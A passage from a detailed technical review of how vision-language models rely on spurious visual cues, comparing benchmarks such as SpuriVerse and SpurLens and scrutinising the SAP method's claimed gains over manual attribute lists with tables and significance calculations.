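People accepted only about 11% of GPT-4o's explanations, so such explanations should not be used unchecked. GPT-4V's answers in SAP are probably much more reliable, because deciding whether a road is part of a truck is easier than explaining an error. For example, someone can agree that an umbrella is not rain and still doubt that the umbrella caused the wrong answer.

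The prompt also made false positives more likely, because it described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation" and requested the top two spurious attributes. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o might have proposed fewer attributes and the reviewers might have accepted a larger share of them. The reviewers were also building a benchmark, so they may have rejected some correct explanations because the examples were unclear.

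Two members of the team did the reviewing. The paper says they annotated "with agreement" but does not report how often they agreed independently. They did not review the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had not attributed to a spurious cue, so the figures do not show how many cues it missed.

In the last stage, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each accepted case, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then made ten pictures from each description. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue. This test changes the cue deliberately, as UNMASK does, but the samples are small. If a cue has no effect and a model answers 70% of the questions correctly either way, there is still an 11% chance that the model will show a drop this large. With three such models that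 make independent errors, the chance that at least one will show it is 29%. The real figure is probably lower, because the models were tested on the same pictures and tend to make similar mistakes, but some of the 124 cases may still be coincidences.

SpuriVerse also defines spurious cues more broadly than SAP does. In 37.1% of the cases, the model focused on the most prominent part of the image instead of the part the question was about. Another 33.1% involved objects that often occur together, which is closer to the example of the road under a truck.

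*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) presents another benchmark, which relies more heavily on GPT-4V. It starts with 10,773 images that CLIP misclassified, mostly from ObjectNet and the rest from versions of ImageNet. The correct category had to be outside CLIP's top three guesses but within its top 20 or 40, to exclude images with wrong labels or too little visible evidence. For each image, GPT-4 listed up to five core attributes from the correct label and up to five spurious ones from the labels CLIP preferred. GPT-4V then used these lists to write multiple-choice questions for 2,400 of the images.

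This procedure assumes that spurious cues caused CLIP's errors, which is the kind of explanation that people usually rejected in SpuriVerse. The main text reports only one human check, in which the team removed questions that "do not align with human knowledge", and does not give the number removed or a rate of agreement. GPT-4V had the highest score without special prompting, 80.9%, but it had written the questions itself. The score also doesn't measure how well GPT-4V separates core attributes from spurious ones, because the questions ask what an object is.

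High agreement rates in other studies refer to different questions:

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a cue explains GPT-4o's error | Accepted 11.3% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Whether a cue is visible in an image | Agreed with the detector on 92.5% for COCO and 89.4% for ImageNet |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Whether an edited text keeps its correct label | 94 of 100 did |

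For 20 pairs of objects and cues, Hosseini and colleagues also recalculated the accuracy gaps using human judgements of whether the cue was present. The new gaps correlated with SpurLens's own at 0.988. On this basis, they describe SpurLens's rankings as consistent with human judgement. Neither of their human studies asked whether the cues were spurious, so a person could confirm that a picture contains a vegetable without agreeing that "vegetable" is a spurious cue for "carrot".

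They also compared GPT-4's proposals with those of two other language models. Between 42% and 52% of the other models' proposals were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's, and 62% to 69% were at least closely related. The lists therefore depend a good deal on the language model, and even where the models agree, they may be making the same mistake.

UNMASK's results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, allow a rough comparison with human judgement. Human annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, because classifiers tend to treat such mentions as signs of toxicity. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female", and included three patterns that the annotations lacked. One of these was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points, the largest effect of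 any pattern. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so many people would call it a core attribute. Confirming with UNMASK that a classifier relies on a pattern therefore doesn't establish that it shouldn't.

### Results for newer models

An updated version of SpurLens tests Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. The model's accuracy was lower on images without the selected cue, by 9.7 points on HardImageNet, 13.8 on the 100 ImageNet categories and 10.5 on COCO. The gap is smaller than the older Qwen2-VL's on COCO and larger on the other two, but Hosseini and colleagues warn against comparing models this way, partly because SpurLens can choose different cues for each. The update also tests a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which recognised a gymnastics bar 22.7 points less often in images without a foam pit.

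These results measure whether a cue misleads a model, not whether the model can identify the cue as spurious. Naming a cue does not reliably protect a model from it. When Hosseini and colleagues warned Qwen2-VL about the strongest cue for each object, the accuracy gap on HardImageNet grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points. In the conference version of the SpuriVerse paper, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, and its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. That is barely above the 40.7% expected from guessing, although the questions were unusually hard for GPT-4o because they had been selected based on its own errors.

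SAP needs the more basic ability to decide whether a visible thing is part of the object. Measuring it would require people and a model to judge the same object-attribute pairs separately, including pairs the model had not proposed. None of the studies above does this, so they don't show how often people and models agree on SAP's central question.

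## What happens to accuracy when spurious attributes are removed

Even a correct list of spurious attributes is useful only if acting on it makes a classifier more accurate. The simplest way is to delete the listed attributes from the attribute pool. Tian and colleagues did this by hand for two few-shot methods and accuracy on new categories rose, but accuracy fell when they did it for classifiers that use CLIP without further training.

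### What deletion changes

In the formula for CLIP's predictions, an attribute appears only in the category text $t_c$. Deleting "road" from the text for "freight truck" changes that text's vector, and therefore its similarity to every image. The training and test photographs still show trucks on roads, and their vectors still contain information about the road.

Suppose a classifier scores "mountain bike" by averaging an image's similarity to three attribute texts, and the best rival category scores 0.230. With invented similarities for two pictures of mountain bikes, the scores might be:

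| Picture | "wheels" | "handle" | "trees" | Average with "trees" | Average without "trees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike in front of a white wall | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.217 | 0.245 |
| Bike half hidden in a forest | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.240 | 0.215 |

Deleting "trees" corrects the first prediction but makes the second wrong, so whether overall accuracy rises depends on how many pictures of each kind the test set contains.

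A classifier can also rely on surroundings that its texts never mention. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption for a truck on a road may name only the truck, so "a photo of a freight truck" can come to match pictures of roads. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of bias in *SAGE*, where they tested three CLIP models on Waterbirds with texts that named only the type of bird. Average accuracy was between 80.4% and 88.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was between 27.5% and 41.0%. The names "waterbird" and "landbird" hint at a background, so the texts may be partly responsible for the gap.

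Tian and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning the text cannot stop a model from learning spurious features from its training images. This is why they also developed SAS, which adds pictures of the cues and an extra loss. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that edits the images as well. One version makes two copies of each picture, one showing only the object and the other only the background. Training then minimises

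$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises the model for missing the object in the first copy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ penalises it for reporting the object in the second, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A model that reports a truck on an empty road is penalised directly, whereas deleting a word from a text adds no such penalty.

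Ye and colleagues' own method changes only the wording and needs no list of cues. For each image, it tries many templates, such as "a photo of a ...", and keeps those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest category similarities.

### Removing attributes by hand

The manual inspection by Tian and colleagues covered datasets of aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures. The attributes they marked as spurious made up less than 7% of the pool in each. Deleting these attributes had the following effect on new-category accuracy in the base-to-new test:

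| Dataset | CPL, full pool | CPL, after deletion | ArGue, full pool | ArGue, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft) | 38.85% | 41.33% | 38.80% | 41.60% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 79.65% | 82.36% | 80.48% | 81.94% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 80.43% | 82.16% | 77.96% | 78.75% |
| DTD (textures) | 62.27% | 64.77% | 67.03% | 68.47% |
| Average | 65.30% | 67.66% | 66.07% | 67.69% |

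Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.36 points for CPL and 1.62 for ArGue. It also rose on the base categories, by 0.39 and 0.32 points respectively. Each figure is an average of three runs. Tian and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every comparison.

Telling the language model to describe only the object raised ArGue's average accuracy on new categories by just 0.26 points, to 66.33%. The instructions removed only about a twentieth of the spurious attributes, so this is a much weaker treatment than deletion. The gain could easily be variation between runs, or the new instructions may have changed other attributes too.

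The accuracy gains are surprisingly large given how few attributes are deleted. With three attributes for each of the 100 aircraft categories, ArGue's pool would contain 300 attributes, of which about 15 were spurious. Deleting them would change the texts of at most 15 categories. If only those categories benefited, their accuracy would have to rise by about 18 points on average to produce the overall gain of 2.80 points.

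The benefit more likely spreads to other categories. Once "sky" is removed from one aircraft's text, the model should assign fewer pictures of other aircraft to that category. Cleaner texts for the base categories also change what the model learns in training. Cleaning only the base categories' texts, and then only the new categories' texts, would show how much each contributes.

CPL gained 2.71 points on scenes and 2.50 on textures, compared with 2.48 on aircraft and 1.73 on flowers, even though scene and texture images often have no clear main object. If the benefit came from separating objects from their surroundings, one would expect smaller gains where that distinction is unclear, so these results are a reason for caution about that explanation.

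### Images without the listed cues

Tian and colleagues also measured accuracy on a "counter group", the test images that remain after filtering out those most similar to the identified spurious attributes. The average accuracies on new categories were:

| Method | All test images | Counter group |
|---|---|---|
| CPL, full pool | 65.30% | 45.86% |
| CPL, after deletion | 67.66% | 53.54% |
| ArGue, full pool | 66.07% | 44.70% |
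| ArGue, after deletion | 67.69% | 52.38% |

Both methods gained 7.68 points on the counter group, three to five times as much as on all images. The largest gain was on textures, where ArGue rose from 40.12% to 50.19%. After deletion, accuracy on the counter group was still 14 to 15 points lower than on the full test set. Reliance on the missing cues may explain only part of this gap, as with PromptSRC's lower accuracy on such images.

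The large gain is weaker evidence than it looks because the test is circular. The identified attributes determine both which words to delete and which images to keep. If "road" is on the list, the counter group consists of trucks without roads, which a text containing "road" describes badly. Deleting the word should therefore improve accuracy on that group almost by construction.

The same would happen with a core attribute. Wheels are part of a truck, but deleting "wheels" from the truck's text would probably raise accuracy if the test used only pictures where the wheels are hidden. A fairer test would choose the images independently of the attribute list, for example by having people who have not seen it mark photographs with unusual surroundings.

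The two sets of results also suggest that deletion has a cost. If the counter group makes up a share $p$ of the test images, the overall gain is

$$\text{gain}_{\text{all}} = p \cdot \text{gain}_{\text{counter}} + (1-p) \cdot \text{gain}_{\text{rest}}$$

CPL's average gains are 2.36 and 7.68 points, so its accuracy on the remaining images must have fallen if $p$ is more than about 31%. For ArGue, the threshold is about 21%. Tian and colleagues do not report the size of the counter group, but by their count of images with at least one of SAP's attributes, between 37% and 57% of the images in these four datasets contain none.

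If the counter groups were about that large, accuracy on images with the cues fell in seven of the eight comparisons. For CPL on aircraft, the loss would be about 2 points. These estimates are rough because SAP's lists differ from the human ones and the shares cover whole datasets, not just the new categories. But such a loss would be expected if the deleted words had helped the models recognise objects in their usual surroundings.

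### Removal without training

Another experiment by Tian and colleagues clearly shows the drop in accuracy. They deleted spurious attributes from two methods that use CLIP without further training. DCLIP averages an image's similarity to texts such as "freight truck, which has large wheels". CuPL does the same with whole sentences written by a language model.

| Method | ImageNet | DTD (textures) | ImageNet-A | Average of seven datasets |
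|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no attributes | 66.54% | 44.84% | 49.32% | 65.42% |
| DCLIP | 68.52% | 45.52% | 49.88% | 66.58% |
| DCLIP, after deletion | 67.67% | 45.06% | 49.30% | 65.83% |
| CuPL | 69.99% | 47.32% | 50.14% | 67.69% |
| CuPL, after deletion | 68.70% | 46.06% | 49.28% | 66.79% |

Accuracy fell for both methods on all seven datasets. On average, DCLIP lost about two-thirds of its advantage over plain CLIP, and CuPL lost two-fifths.

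The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its table. In the text, DCLIP falls from 63.23% to 62.49% and CuPL from 64.34% to 63.45%. The table's averages are probably correct, because they agree with the results for the individual datasets. The drops are almost the same size in both.

Tian and colleagues suggest that spurious attributes improve accuracy on natural images by strengthening a bias that CLIP already has. This makes sense for photographs of objects in their usual surroundings. ImageNet-A is a harder case because it consists of images that earlier classifiers got wrong. Removing spurious attributes lowered accuracy there too, leaving both methods slightly below plain CLIP, so removal does not always help on shifted test sets.

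The choice of datasets does not fully explain why deleting spurious attributes helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. Both experiments included a texture dataset, where deletion raised accuracy on new categories by 2.50 points for CPL and 1.44 for ArGue but lowered it by 0.46 for DCLIP and 1.26 for CuPL.

Training is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. If a base category's text contains "road", few-shot training can fit the training images better by strengthening the match between the text and roads. The stronger match may be useless or harmful for new categories, and deleting the word would prevent it. Without training, this overfitting cannot occur, so deletion only removes a helpful cue. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it.

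### Random words can work as well as real attributes

Deleting an attribute changes the number of texts as well as their meaning, and the number can affect accuracy by itself. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced DCLIP's attributes with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57% with the random text and 58.56% with the real attributes, compared with 57.34% for plain CLIP.

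They attribute most of the improvement to averaging. Each addition moves the vector for "freight truck" a little, and the average of many such vectors may represent the category better than any one of them. On three of the ImageNet variants, random text even did better than real attributes:

| Test set | CLIP | Real attributes (DCLIP) | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 65.97% | 65.12% | 67.31% |
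| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.73% | 41.09% | 42.00% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.63% | 29.19% | 31.52% |

The meaning of the attributes still has some effect. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole attribute lists between categories, so that a truck might get the description of a bird, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, below plain CLIP. When they instead drew attributes at random from all the lists, accuracy was 58.16% if every category got the same set and 56.82% if each got a different set of the usual size. Irrelevant text seems to do less harm when all categories share it, probably because it then affects their scores in similar ways.

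DCLIP includes the category name in every text, so averaging over more texts may only improve the representation of the name. To separate this effect from that of the attributes' meaning, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, kept the name in only one text. The language model's attributes then gave 61.99% accuracy on ImageNet, barely more than plain CLIP's 61.87%. Five attributes per category, chosen with the help of labelled images, gave 62.57%. The benefit of choosing attributes this way was larger on some other datasets, reaching 6.6 points on satellite images. Well-chosen attributes can therefore add information, but those a language model proposes from the category name alone often add little.

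In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, removing the class name from every text cut accuracy with language-model attributes from 59.47% to 15.50% on ImageNet, and from 33.75% to 9.60% on ImageNet-Sketch. Choosing attributes from the same pool by how well they matched ImageNet's training images raised the ImageNet figure to 19.40%. With the name restored and five attributes per category, choosing them from images had almost no advantage, at 59.53% against 59.47%. Using 100 attributes raised accuracy to 60.80%, but according to the paper, much of any such gain comes from averaging.

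Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, described each image by its similarity to every attribute, with category names removed. They then checked whether each image's nearest neighbours were the same as in DINOv2, a separate image model. Neighbours based on real attributes matched DINOv2's better than those based on random text, even though real attributes and random text gave comparable classification accuracy. This is evidence that real attributes capture something about the images, but not that a classifier uses that information when the category name is also present.

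### The control the removal experiments need

None of these random-text experiments involved CPL or ArGue, which train on images and may respond differently. But they show that editing the texts can change accuracy for reasons other than the meaning of the edited words. One could test for this by deleting the same number of randomly chosen attributes from the same categories. Repeating this, say, 20 times would give a range of gains to compare with the 2.36 points for CPL and 1.62 for ArGue. If random deletion often did as well, the gains could not be credited to finding the spurious attributes.

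Keeping to the same categories matters because Roth and colleagues found that random differences between categories' texts can lower accuracy. Another version would replace each spurious attribute with a random word instead of deleting it, which would keep the number of texts constant.

Deleting only core attributes would also be a useful test. A language model describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless drawings. Deleting "red" might well improve accuracy on the sketches, even though the colour is part of the fruit. A gain after deletion therefore shows that an attribute was unhelpful on the test images, but not that it was spurious.

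Some indirect evidence suggests that list length is not the whole explanation. Cutting ArGue's lists from 15 attributes to three improved results by only 0.34 points, much less than the 1.62 points gained by deleting about 6% of the pool. Roth and colleagues also got similar accuracy with half or twice as many random texts, so losing a few texts should hardly affect DCLIP. Deleting DCLIP's spurious attributes probably lowered its accuracy because of what those attributes meant.

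The deleted spurious attributes may also have been unusually influential. ArGue exponentiates each text's score before adding the scores, so a single text can supply nearly all of a category's total. Deleting any dominant attribute could help by giving the others more influence, whether or not it describes part of the object. Any randomly chosen attributes deleted for comparison should therefore influence the score about as much as the spurious ones.

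As a related control for SAS, Tian and colleagues compared generated pictures of spurious attributes with the same number of generated pictures of the categories. They report no equivalent control for deleting words.

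## Manual and automatic lists compared

Deleting words from an attribute pool can improve results even if the words were not spurious. Testing two lists on the same classifier avoids some of this uncertainty because an error in the starting accuracy, for example, shifts both gains by the same amount. Tian and colleagues report such a test on four categories in an appendix. Their other results allow a comparison on four whole datasets, though they do not make it.

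### Four ImageNet categories

Using CPL, the researchers took one category at a time, deleted the attributes that either manual inspection or SAP had identified as spurious, and measured that category's accuracy. They averaged the results over the four ImageNet variants, two of which cover only 200 categories.

To make the manual lists, the researchers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether each attribute belonged to the main object, and they counted it as spurious only if the answer was "No". They also consulted Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT for advice, so the manual lists were not entirely independent of language models.

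The results appear in a bar chart. The table below matches the values to categories by their order in the PDF's text layer. Gains are in percentage points.

| Category | CPL, full pool | After manual deletion | After SAP deletion | Manual gain | SAP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal laptop | 78.73% | 81.63% | 83.29% | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Freight truck | 81.04% | 86.55% | 89.28% | 5.51 | 8.24 |
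| Mountain bike | 76.31% | 82.78% | 85.81% | 6.47 | 9.50 |
| Apple pie | 79.58% | 83.46% | 86.05% | 3.88 | 6.47 |
| Average, recalculated | 78.92% | 83.61% | 86.11% | 4.69 | 7.19 |
| Average, as printed | 76.91% | 83.61% | 86.11% | 6.70 | 9.20 |

The printed averages for the two kinds of deletion match their bars, but the one for the full pool is two points too low, probably because of a typing error for 78.91. If the average were right and one of the four bars wrong, that bar would have to be about eight points lower, below 75%, the lowest label on the chart's axis. Calculating the gains from the printed averages overstates both by two points, but SAP's lead over manual inspection is 2.50 points either way.

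SAP did better in all four categories, by 1.66 to 3.03 points. On average, manual deletion removed 22% of CPL's errors and SAP removed 34%. Some of this difference may be sampling error.

### Why SAP's lists might have worked better

Tian and colleagues criticise manual inspection for letting in chance associations. These associations are unlikely to explain SAP's lead, because deleting an attribute that the classifier ignores should make little difference.

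If the researchers and GPT-4V had judged the same attributes and agreed on which ones were part of the object, SAP's lists would have been the same as the manual ones or shorter, because its threshold can remove non-core attributes from the list but not add any. SAP could then have done better only if the manual lists included surroundings that were helping the classifier.

More likely, the two methods judged different attributes. The researchers inspected the attributes already in CPL's pool, while SAP gets its candidates from GPT-4V's descriptions of the training images. SAP may also have deleted more. It lists four spurious attributes for each of the four ImageNet categories, while manual inspection marked only 5.7% of CPL's attributes on the four datasets with a reported rate. If each category has ten attributes, the number CPL puts in a prompt, that is slightly more than one attribute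 for every two categories. Manual inspection may have marked more in the four ImageNet categories, but Tian and colleagues published only SAP's lists for them, so readers cannot tell which deletions made the difference.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers matched SAP's phrases to CPL's vocabulary of colours, materials, shapes and similar attributes. Deleting "dining car" from the attributes of "apple pie" has no effect unless CPL had assigned that phrase, or a similar one, to the category.

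The categories with the most heavily weighted spurious attributes did not gain the most, although they might be expected to if SAP's weights measure how much a classifier relies on an attribute. The truck's spurious attributes had the highest average weight and the laptop's the second highest, but the mountain bike gained the most and the laptop the least. The rank correlation between weight and gain is zero, but four categories are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

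### Four whole datasets

The manual deletions on aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures can be compared with SAP's results on the same datasets, which Tian and colleagues report separately. Both sets of results use the base-to-new test and the same starting figures. Accuracy on new categories was:

| Dataset | CPL, manual | CPL, SAP | ArGue, manual | ArGue, SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft) | 41.33% | 40.92% | 41.60% | 39.65% |
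| SUN397 (scenes) | 82.36% | 81.62% | 81.94% | 81.78% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 82.16% | 82.51% | 78.75% | 78.78% |
| DTD (textures) | 64.77% | 65.72% | 68.47% | 68.36% |
| Sum | 270.62 | 270.77 | 270.76 | 268.57 |
| Average (sum divided by 4) | 67.66% | 67.69% | 67.69% | 67.14% |

With CPL, the two averages differ by only 0.04 points before rounding, partly because larger differences cancel out. Manual deletion did better on aircraft and scenes, and SAP did better on flowers and textures. The similar averages are therefore no evidence that the two methods deleted the same attributes.

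With ArGue, manual deletion was ahead by 0.55 points on average. Almost 90% of that difference comes from the aircraft dataset, where SAP was 1.95 points behind. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within 0.16 points of each other. Over all eight comparisons, manual deletion was ahead in five and SAP in three, one of them by 0.03 points.

On the base categories, SAP was slightly ahead with both methods, at 76.22% against 76.18% for CPL and 75.96% against 75.85% for ArGue. These differences are too small to favour either method.

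The gains over the full pool are less certain than the comparison between the lists. All 22 starting figures for CPL, covering base and new categories on 11 datasets, are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published when they introduced the method. Tian and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the figures instead of retraining CPL, so the gains may be partly due to differences in how the two groups ran the model.

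Such differences can be larger than the gains. In a separate test on ImageNet, Tian and colleagues report 69.08% for CPL, while Zhang and colleagues report 73.53%, although the two tests may have used different settings. Such a difference would affect the manual and SAP gains equally, so it would not change which list did better.

SAP's results on the other datasets suggest that its benefit is real but usually smaller. It raised accuracy on new categories for both CPL and ArGue on all 11 datasets, as the averages below show:

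| Datasets | SAP gain with CPL | SAP gain with ArGue |
|---|---|---|
| The four with manual results | 2.39 points | 1.08 points |
| The other seven | 1.05 points | 0.50 points |
| All 11 | 1.54 points | 0.71 points |

The gains on the four datasets with manual results are more than twice those on the other seven. Manual deletion might also help less on those seven, but Tian and colleagues did not test it there.

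### SAP's gain over all ImageNet categories

Tian and colleagues also tested CPL with SAP on the ImageNet variants using all the categories in each. The gains were much smaller than in the four-category test:

| Test set | CPL | CPL with SAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 65.24% | 66.45% | 1.21 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.84% | 51.93% | 1.09 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.10% | 52.61% | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.76% | 77.74% | 0.98 |
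| Average | 61.24% | 62.18% | 0.95 |

The starting figures here cannot come from the original CPL paper, because it tested the variants only with the smaller ResNet-50 encoder. Two other attribute-based methods had even smaller average gains, at 0.64 points for ArGue and 0.49 for MAP, which also gets its attributes from a language model.

The four selected categories gained 7.19 points on average, more than seven times as much as CPL gained over all categories, so they cannot be typical. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. The two experiments also differ because cleaning only the truck's attributes leaves the other categories' texts unchanged, while cleaning every category's attributes changes all the texts an image could be matched to.

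The average gain can be small even when a few categories gain a lot. If 13% of categories gained 7.19 points and the rest gained nothing, the overall gain would be about 0.9 points.

Another experiment suggests that the benefit may be concentrated in a small share of categories. To save time, Tian and colleagues applied their training method, SAS, to only the 10% of ImageNet categories whose spurious attributes had the highest weights relative to all their attributes. This raised the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy by 0.92 points for CoCoOp and 1.19 points for PromptSRC, compared with 1.11 and 1.45 when they applied SAS to every category. Applying SAS to a tenth of the categories thus gave more than four-fifths of the improvement. This is only indirect evidence about SAP, because SAS does not work by deleting words.

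Tian and colleagues do not report results for manual deletion over all ImageNet categories. If the gain from manual deletion shrank in the same proportion as SAP's, it would be about 0.62 points, and SAP would lead by a third of a point instead of two and a half.

The gains on the individual variants do not fit the idea that SAP works mainly by reducing reliance on backgrounds, which should help more on the sketches than on ImageNetV2. With CPL, SAP helped slightly more on ImageNetV2. Adding SAS gave the expected pattern, with total gains of 2.11 points on the sketches and 1.14 on ImageNetV2. With SAP alone, ArGue gained only 0.24 points more on the sketches than on ImageNetV2. The expected difference may not appear consistently because deleting words does too little to counter what the model has learned from its training images.

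### Comparable or better

Tian and colleagues conclude that SAP's performance is "comparable or even outperforms human supervision". Only the four-category test supports the claim that SAP does better. SAP's advantage in that test is consistent, but four categories is a small sample, and the gains in them are far above average.

The whole-dataset results are better evidence that the two are comparable, since they cover hundreds of categories and two methods. They show practically no difference with CPL and a small advantage for manual inspection with ArGue, so they do not support the claim that SAP is better in general. Repeating the runs might also eliminate or reverse a half-point margin in either direction.

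If the two methods performed equally well, SAP would still be the better choice where human judgements are expensive. However, these results compare SAP with inspection by a few researchers who looked at five images per category, so they don't show how it would compare with a more thorough inspection, such as the one by Singla and Feizi.

### Later work

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the four-category test. Tian and colleagues do not mention the test on their project page, which presents SAP and SAS together. They also did not train SAS with manual lists, which would have been another way to compare the two sources.

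Newer automatic methods use other kinds of evidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, train an image-generating model that splits each picture into separate concepts, each represented by a vector. They then train a linear classifier on these vectors to distinguish two categories. For category $c$ and concept $k$, the bias score is

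$$r_{c,k} = \left|\bar{E}_{c,k} \cdot (W_{1,k} - W_{0,k})\right|$$

where $\bar{E}_{c,k}$ is the concept's average vector over the images of category $c$ that the classifier labels most confidently, and $W_{1,k}$ and $W_{0,k}$ are the concept's weights for the two categories. Concepts that score near the top for both categories count as spurious.

Like Singla and Feizi's measure of importance, this score depends on both a feature's weight and its typical value. However, the procedure does not check whether a concept is part of the object. It relies on the assumption that a classifier trained on biased data learns the spurious cues most easily, so a core attribute that is just as easy to learn could also get a high score. Zhao and colleagues judge their method by its accuracy on the combination of category and cue where it performs worst, and do not compare its concepts with a list made by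 people.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method that looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models. The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, where the spurious cue is known to be the background. The method had no labels for the birds or the backgrounds, but "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" were among the words it extracted most often. Researchers could also use a dataset with a known cue to compare people with SAP, by giving both the same pictures and counting how often each identifies the cue. The cue would have to be less obvious than the water behind a bird, which both would probably find.

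## What a per-category comparison can and cannot show

In the four-category test, SAP's lead over manual inspection ranged from 1.66 to 3.03 percentage points. A better list of spurious features could produce gaps of that size, but so could a different result on one or two test images, a favourable choice of categories or a few wrong labels.

### How much one image counts

ImageNetV2 has ten images per category and ImageNet-Sketch has about 50. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R probably contain none of the four categories, so each per-category accuracy rests on about 60 images. One image changes the accuracy by 1.7 points, and SAP's lead for "personal laptop" is a single image.

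Both versions of the classifier see the same images, so the only informative ones are those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. An exact sign test treats each of these as a coin toss. If $n$ images differ and $k$ of them favour the less successful list, the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good lists is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} \qquad (k < n/2)$$

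Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. For one category with 60 images, some possible results are:

| Images favouring SAP | Images favouring manual inspection | SAP's lead | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 points | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3 points | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.3 points | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.0 points | 0.031 |
| 8 | 1 | 11.7 points | 0.039 |
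| 10 | 2 | 13.3 points | 0.039 |

A single category reaches the threshold only if at least six images change, all in the same direction. Six such changes would give a lead of ten points, more than three times the largest lead in the test, so none of the four categories is by itself evidence that SAP's list was better.

### What four categories and three runs add

Pooling the four categories gives about 240 images, and SAP's average lead of 2.50 points corresponds to six of them. If SAP got six images right that manual inspection got wrong, and the reverse never happened, $p$ would be 0.031. With seven images against one it would be 0.070, and with eight against two 0.109. SAP's lead is therefore significant only if SAP got every image right that manual deletion did. That would be surprising, since deleting a word usually helps with some pictures and hurts with others.

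One can also apply a sign test to categories instead of images. SAP led in all four, which gives a $p$ of 0.125. Four categories are too few for a significant result, because this test also needs at least six that all favour the same method.

The evidence that deleting attributes helped at all in these categories is stronger. SAP's average gain over the full pool is a net improvement of about 17 images, which would be significant even if 20 images had changed for the worse. Manual deletion's net improvement is about 11 images, which would be significant if no more than seven had changed for the worse.

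These calculations weight every image equally, but Tian and colleagues say that they averaged over the variants, which suggests that they weighted every test set equally. If so, and if only two sets contain the category, one ImageNetV2 photograph changes the average by five points and one sketch changes it by about one. The standard error of an accuracy near 80% would then be 6.9 points instead of 5.2. The laptop's gap could come from the classifier getting one ImageNetV2 photograph right in one more of the three training runs, which would add 1.67 points.

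The paper's results are averages over three runs with different starting values. This reduces the variation caused by training, but all three runs use the same test images. If $\sigma_{\text{images}}$ is the error from having only 60 images and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the variation between runs, the error of an average over $R$ runs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{images}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}}$$

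Suppose the limited number of images contributes 5.2 points of error and variation between runs contributes 2. The total error is 5.6 points with one run, 5.3 with three and 5.2 with a hundred. Three runs produce 180 predictions per category from only 60 images, so a sign test that treated them as 180 separate images would greatly overstate the evidence. Comparing two lists on the same images reduces the error, but extra runs still do not remove it.

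### Which test sets contain the four categories

The four names are "personal laptop", "freight truck", "mountain bike" and "apple pie". "Mountain bike" is on ImageNet's "browse synsets" page, and ImageNet also has a "laptop" category. The 1,000 categories do not seem to include "freight truck" or "apple pie" under those names, and the nearest are "trailer truck" and "potpie". Apple pie is a category in Food101, another dataset that Tian and colleagues use.

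ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 categories, but ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 each. The class list in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, has none of the four names. The closest match is "pickup truck". *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) prints two class lists for ImageNet-A in its appendix. The first matches ImageNet-R's. The second also has none of the four names; it includes a garbage truck, a tricycle and a unicycle, but no laptop, bicycle or pie.

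The absence of laptops from ImageNet-A fits the way its creators chose categories. They wanted every mistake to be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, so they avoided categories that tend to overlap. ImageNet has separate categories for laptops and notebook computers, which few people could tell apart.

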